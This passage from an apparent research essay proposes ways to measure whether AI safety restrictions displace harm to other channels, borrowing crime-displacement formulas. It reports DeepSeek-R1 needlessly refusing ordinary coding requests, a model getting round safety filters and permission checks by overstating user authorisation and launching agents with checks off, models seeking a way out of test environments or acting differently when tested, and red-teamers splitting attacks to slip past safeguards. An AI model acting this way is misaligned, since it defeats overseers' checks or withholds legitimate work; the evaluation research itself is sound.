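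The refusals are the clearer result. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals came from the weights. In some cases the model's reasoning included a plan for a full answer, but its output was a refusal. If DeepSeek trained the model to avoid sensitive political subjects, that training appears to have also made it needlessly refuse some ordinary programming requests.

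CrowdStrike acknowledges that the link between political training and insecure code is a hypothesis. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected its code. This would resemble the experiments in which training on insecure code led to malicious advice, but in the opposite direction. The insecure code would be a side effect rather than displacement, since the political training was not meant to reduce it.

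Other explanations are possible. The model may have learned from less code, or worse code, connected with Tibet than with richer places. An unusual detail in the instructions may also make its code worse, whether or not the detail is political. The prompt about Tibet also mentioned an industrial control system, so the fairest comparison is with a prompt that places the same system elsewhere, rather than one with no details. The scoring model could also have graded answers more harshly when a sensitive name appeared. It agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of 85 sampled answers, but its errors could still have been more common for some names than for others.

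Any single figure could also be due to chance. Each version of the background line produced at most 250 answers, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. With 120 altered versions, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none had any effect. Retesting the Tibet prompt alone, with new tasks, would avoid this problem.

CrowdStrike included the Islamic State among the backgrounds it tested but did not report how secure the resulting code was. Most models would associate the group with something bad for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics, so if that code was equally insecure, a general reaction to disreputable clients would be a better explanation than Chinese political training.

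Researchers could test CrowdStrike's hypothesis directly by training one copy of a model to avoid politically sensitive subjects and a second copy on the same amount of neutral material. They would give both copies the same programming tasks before and after this training. Some tasks would mention politically sensitive places, and others would mention equally obscure places with no political significance. If the hypothesis is right, code for the tasks that mention sensitive places should become less secure in the first copy only.

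CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them at the end of its report, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. That is a reason to want an independent replication. One should be feasible because DeepSeek-R1's weights are public and CrowdStrike listed the background lines it used, with some company names removed. But it described most of the 50 programming tasks only by category, so another team would have to write those tasks itself.

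## How an evaluation can detect displacement

Nobody can tell whether xAI's paywall moved explicit images to the company's separate site, because nobody counted the images there beforehand. A developer planning a restriction can avoid this gap by choosing what to measure before the restriction takes effect.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that can write replies, send emails and export files. It sometimes gives patients' private details to people who have no right to them. The developer plans to train it to refuse requests for these details in its replies, and wants to know whether it will then leak more of them by email or in exported files.

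### Choosing the channels and writing the requests

The evaluator first lists the channels through which details could leak. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* gives police analysts three criteria for a similar task, deciding where crime might move. First, there should be a logical reason to expect displacement to the place being watched. Email qualifies because it can carry the same details as a written reply, but a tool for booking meeting rooms does not. Second, the place should be a suitable size, since a modest shift would disappear in the figures for a whole city. The hospital's evaluator should therefore count email leaks separately instead of pooling all the assistant's tool calls. Third, nothing else should be changing there. If the developer updates the email tool in the same week, a rise in leaks could come from the update.

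Displacement may be more likely in a channel that is harder to measure. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that, across 102 studies of crime prevention, researchers checked 272 times whether crime had moved to other places and found that it had in 23% of these checks. They checked only 80 times whether offenders had switched to different targets, but found this in 33% of them.

The evaluator then writes matched requests. For example, a man might ask for his former wife's new address with her record already open in the conversation. In one version, the assistant can only reply in writing, and in another it can also send emails and export files. The sentence "Let me have her address" works in both, so the wording can't explain a difference in the results. The harm is the same on every channel because in each case he learns where she lives. The version with every channel open matters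 because a model that can only write has no other way to leak the address.

A model may refuse a request in one phrasing and accept it in another, so Gupta and colleagues varied the phrasing. They made requests directly, indirectly, with a justification or role-play, and in a structured format suited to tools, and wrote a second wording for each.

### Testing with and without the restriction

To get an unrestricted version, the evaluator can switch off a filter or delete an instruction and leave everything else the same. Training is harder to undo, so the developer should save a copy of the model just before the training that restricts it. They can then train one copy on written refusals and another on the same number of ordinary examples, and give both the same requests. Any difference between the two comes from the refusals and not from further training in general. Comparing an aligned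 model with its base model, as Sun and colleagues did in their study of bias, also includes the effects of everything else the model learned in between.

The evaluator also needs a control, a behaviour that the restriction should not affect but that would change if the model became less active or less competent. The hospital could count how often the assistant sends an appointment reminder to the wrong patient. If leaks by email and misdirected reminders both fall by half, the assistant may just be sending fewer emails.

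A control for a filter is fairly easy to find, but refusal training might also make the assistant more careful with reminders. A copy of the assistant trained on ordinary examples is therefore a more reliable control than any single behaviour, if the developer has the resources to train one.

### Scoring harm and harmless use

The evaluator should score each channel by whether the harm occurred, not by whether the model refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives an example. When a user asked for the dose of a drug to inject, the model declined to name one but gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict scoring counted many such answers as harmful, even though many of them discouraged drug use. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed the issue.

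Fixed rules can check most tool calls, but written answers usually need a judge. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 decide which written answers were refusals, and it agreed with Claude Fable 5 on 97.4% of 538 examples. Both judges come from the same company and could make the same mistakes, so it would be better to have people check a sample. Mistakes matter less if they are equally common with and without the restriction, because they mostly cancel out. They are a bigger problem if the restriction changes how the model writes, since a judge could mistake an apologetic tone for a refusal.

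Every version of the model should also get harmless requests, such as a patient asking for their own test results. Restrictions can interfere with these requests, and an evaluation that measures only harm would miss it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that these safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

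### The displacement ratio

The simplest measure of how much behaviour moved is the *displacement ratio*:

displacement ratio = rise on the unrestricted channels / fall on the restricted channel

In the earlier invented example of displacement, harmful written answers fell by 35 per 100 requests and harmful tool calls rose by 15, so the ratio of the rise to the fall is 15/35, or 0.43. A ratio of 0 means harmful tool calls did not change, and a ratio of 1 means they rose enough to cancel out the whole reduction in harmful written answers. The ratio is negative if harmful tool calls also fall.

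The ratio of the rise on one channel to the fall on the other is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of the behaviour on both. In Sun and colleagues' results for Llama 3 70B, implicit bias rose by 27.3 points and explicit bias fell by 41.5. If the points were equivalent, the ratio of 0.66 would mean that about two-thirds of the bias had moved. But an unbiased model would score 0% on the explicit test and 50% on the implicit one, so the range from no bias to complete bias is 100 points on the explicit test and only 50 on the implicit one.

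If both scores run from 0 for no bias to 100 for complete bias, implicit bias rises from 28.2 to 82.8, and the ratio doubles to 1.32. The same results can therefore suggest that alignment training reduced or increased overall bias, depending on the scale. Neither figure is reliable, because nobody has established that a point of explicit bias does as much harm as a point of implicit bias on either scale.

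The hospital test avoids some of this difficulty by counting the same harm on every channel. Some leaks are still worse than others. An exported file might contain a thousand patients' records, while a written reply reveals one address. The evaluator could weight each leak by its severity, but people will disagree about the weights, so it may be more useful to publish the weight at which the restriction stops being worthwhile.

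The restriction led to 35 fewer harmful answers and 15 more harmful tool calls, so it increased total harm if a harmful tool call is more than 35/15, or about 2.33, times as bad as a harmful answer. Someone who thinks a fraudulent payment is ten times as bad as a paragraph of bad advice can conclude that the restriction made things worse.

### A measure from crime research

The displacement ratio does not account for changes that would have happened anyway. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure that does, which they used to evaluate burglary prevention schemes in Britain. Their *weighted displacement quotient* (WDQ) compares crime in three areas. A is where the scheme operates, B is where crime might move, and C is a similar area that the scheme should not affect. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the formula is:

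WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Using the WDQ on AI models is a proposal, not an established practice. A would be harm on the restricted channel, B harm on an unrestricted one, and C the control behaviour.

In an invented test of the hospital assistant, written leaks fall from 40 to 10, leaks by email rise from 20 to 26, and misdirected reminders stay at 50. The top of the formula is 26/50 − 20/50, or 0.12, and the bottom is 10/50 − 40/50, or −0.6. The WDQ is therefore −0.2, so displacement cancelled a fifth of the gain. A negative WDQ indicates displacement and a positive WDQ indicates spread of restraint, whereas the displacement ratio uses the opposite signs. A WDQ below −1 means that the displacement is larger than the gain.

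When the control does not change, the WDQ gives the same answer as the simple ratio (6/30). The two differ when the control changes. The number of leaks is the same in every row of this table:

| Misdirected reminders, before and after | WDQ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | −0.20 | Displacement offset a fifth of the gain |
| 50 and 65 | 0 | Leaks by email rose only in line with the control |
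| 50 and 40 | −0.45 | Leaks by email rose while the control fell, so displacement was larger than it looked |

This adjustment assumes that leaks would otherwise have changed in the same proportion as the control. That is plausible for burglary in two similar neighbourhoods, but less so for two behaviours of an AI model. The WDQ is also misleading when a restriction fails. If written leaks rise relative to the control, the denominator becomes positive, and a rise in leaks by email then produces a positive WDQ, as if restraint had spread. The evaluator should therefore check that the restriction worked before interpreting the WDQ.

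Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, applied the WDQ to crime around five redeveloped housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. She calculated it for several periods and for two rings around the sites, one from 0 to 1,000 feet and one from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. The results for Washington consistently indicated a diffusion of benefits, but those for Milwaukee were mixed. An evaluator with results like Milwaukee's could reach almost any conclusion by choosing the ring and period afterwards, which is another reason to choose the channels in advance.

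Cahill also cautions that the WDQ is descriptive. It can indicate that displacement may have occurred, but not the absolute amount. For that, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the *total net effect* (TNE), which needs raw counts:

TNE = (A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

In the invented test with a steady control, the TNE is 30 − 6, or 24 fewer leaks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* includes an example from a real policing project. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 nearby, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The project therefore prevented about 131 crimes, about 27 of them in the nearby area.

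A developer who has a second copy of the model, trained on ordinary examples, can compare the two copies directly on each channel and doesn't need either formula. The WDQ would be more useful after release, when only one version is running and the number of requests varies from week to week.

### How many requests are enough

It takes far more requests to detect displacement than to show that a restriction works. If an evaluator gives each version of the model its own set of independent requests, the number needed for each version is roughly:

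n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the rate of harm without the restriction, and p₁ is the rate with it. The constant 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Change in the rate of harm | Requests needed for each version |
|---|---|
| Falls from 40% to 10% | 29 |
| Rises from 20% to 35% | 135 |
| Rises from 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
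| Rises from 20% to 22% | 6,500 |

With 100 requests for each version, an evaluator would almost certainly detect a fall in harmful written answers from 40% to 10%, but would detect a rise in harmful tool calls from 20% to 25% only about 13% of the time. In the invented hospital test, if each count came from 100 requests, the rise from 20 to 26 leaks could easily be due to chance, and so could the WDQ of −0.2.

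Criminologists have had the same problem. *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* argues, using the example of a policing experiment in Minneapolis, that conventional studies are unlikely to be powerful enough to examine displacement, partly because researchers design them to detect the main effect. It calls for studies designed to measure displacement and diffusion.

The formula also assumes that each request is a new situation. Running one request ten times, or rewording it, provides less information than writing ten different ones. If requests come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, n requests provide as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. Gupta and colleagues' 384 harmful requests fell into 128 clusters of three, and their margins of error account for this. If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 384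 requests would provide as much information as 192 independent ones.

An evaluation needs fewer requests if it gives the same ones to the restricted and unrestricted versions of the model. Most requests will have the same result both times, and only the ones that change provide evidence. Suppose the restriction turns a safe response harmful for 7.5% of requests and a harmful response safe for another 2.5%, a net rise in harmful responses of 5 percentage points. About 310 requests would be enough to detect that rise, compared with 1,090 for each version if the two versions received different requests.

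Testing more channels produces more false alarms. If an evaluator tests ten unrestricted channels and none has changed, they still have about a 40% chance of finding a significant change on at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the number of requests needed from 1,090 to about 1,850. An alternative that needs fewer requests is to name in advance the one or two channels most likely to change, and to treat a rise on any other channel as a reason to test it again with new requests.

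Some lists of side effects are too long to be explained by false alarms alone. Chand and colleagues found that about 151 of their 480 measurements of untargeted biases were significantly worse, when chance would have produced about 12.

### Channels that nobody listed

A model may use a channel that the evaluator did not think of. In Ensign and colleagues' experiments, one small model avoided answering by calling a tool that only produced a random word. People can find cases like this by reading complete transcripts, including those that the scoring rules marked as safe.

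In a broader search, Anthropic had two AI models conduct about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1. These investigators could play the user, write the background instructions, add tools and invent the tools' results. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, also scored the transcripts for a long list of behaviours. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in this search, including very long tasks, groups of AI agents and languages other than English. It also wants more scenarios with tasks that cannot be completed inside the test environment, since models sometimes respond to these by looking for a way out of it.

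A channel that the evaluation doesn't list may be another AI model. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to use the model to reproduce known computer attacks. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. In ten cases, the testers split the job into requests that looked harmless on their own. In four of these, they got a working attack by having a weaker model supply the crucial steps. An evaluator who scored only Fable 5.1's answers would have found little that broke the rules.

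Some behaviour is so rare that only monitoring of real use is likely to find it. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In even rarer cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At that rate, a test with 1,090 requests would have at most about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

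Anthropic reports that the model was trying to complete the user's task and not pursuing a goal of its own. This fits the comparison with a firm, because the model's aim stayed the same when one way of achieving it was blocked. But these cases do not show how much the filters and checks changed the model's behaviour, because there is no count of how often it took similar shortcuts when nothing blocked it.

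Monitoring can also detect users who move from one product to another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests checking whether specific offenders from one area turn up in another. A company could similarly count the accounts that took a request to a product with tools after its chat product refused it. The company would need to start counting requests to each product before the restriction. Tracking people this way raises privacy concerns, so the company might publish only totals.

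### What Anthropic already tests

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 include most parts of this design, but in separate experiments.

| What Anthropic tested | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Comparison with and without a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 16 policy areas in seven languages | The same areas and languages | With and without the chat product's instructions |
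| Coding agent | 61 prompts, ten runs each | 61 prompts, ten runs each | None in this test |
| Agent that operates a computer | 112 tasks | None reported | None in this test |

The test of written answers is close to the first half of a displacement experiment, because it measures how much the chat product's instructions, which include safety guidance, restrict written harm. Without the instructions, 5.33% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmful. With them, the figure was 0.47%, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

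The model refused 90.3% of the malicious coding prompts and 85.7% of the harmful computer tasks. The coding and computer-use agents received different requests, and neither set was matched with the written requests, so these figures do not show a gap between channels. They also do not show whether safety instructions for written answers would change what the model does as an agent. Anthropic could test this by turning its written requests into agent tasks and running them with and without those instructions.

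Its filters are a better example of a side effect. If a request to Fable 5.1 triggers the hacking filter, the product can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This matters for *prompt injection*, which means hiding an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. The security company Gray Swan repeatedly tried this on coding tasks, and 9.26% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. But Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when Opus 4.8 responded, and none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

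A filter against hacking may therefore have made the product more vulnerable to a different kind of attack. This evidence is inconclusive, because the filter determined which model received each request, and the requests it passed on may already have been more dangerous. In another set of attacks, the success rate was below 0.1% whichever model responded. A matched test would send the same attacks to Fable 5.1 with the filter on and off.

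Anthropic also ran about 720 simulated conversations with its safeguards in place, and found that handing conversations over to other models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. This happens because the model that takes over is less well aligned, so the decline comes from the product's design rather than a shift within one model.

OpenAI's experiment with safe completions made the right kind of comparison, between two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, but it scored only their written answers.

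### Objections to this kind of testing

Testing two versions of a model on three channels, with 1,090 harmful and 1,090 harmless requests, would take 13,080 runs. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment used 17,420, so the computing cost should not be a serious obstacle for a large developer. Writing so many distinct situations, and rules for scoring them, would take more work, but the developer could reuse them for later models.

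A developer could also save money by first measuring harm on every channel of the restricted model, then testing the unrestricted version only if some channel had a worrying rate. This could miss displacement that leaves every channel below the threshold for concern, but such cases are the least urgent.

A harder objection is that outsiders usually cannot test an unrestricted version. Anthropic lets some external evaluators test models with and without harmlessness training, but it has tightened its security rules and now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking filters on. Caution is reasonable because an unrestricted model could help someone carry out a real attack.

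Outside researchers could give the developer a confidential set of requests to run on both versions and receive only the scores, but they would have to trust the developer to run the test properly. Vetted organisations may be able to do more of the testing themselves. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these newer versions are again one underlying model with different safeguards, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted one. Researchers without this access can use openly available models, as Nawal and colleagues did, but the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

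Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic notes that flaws in a simulated environment can let a model recognise that it is being tested. If the model then becomes more careful in all its outputs, the evaluation will understate how much displacement occurs in real use. Realistic tasks reduce this problem, and monitoring after release provides a separate check.

Outsiders could test public products by running a fixed set of harmless and borderline requests every week on each surface a company offers. When the company announced a restriction, they would already have a baseline for the surfaces it left open. Such a test of Grok, running from December 2025, could have shown whether the separate site became more permissive after the paywall, though not how many people went there.
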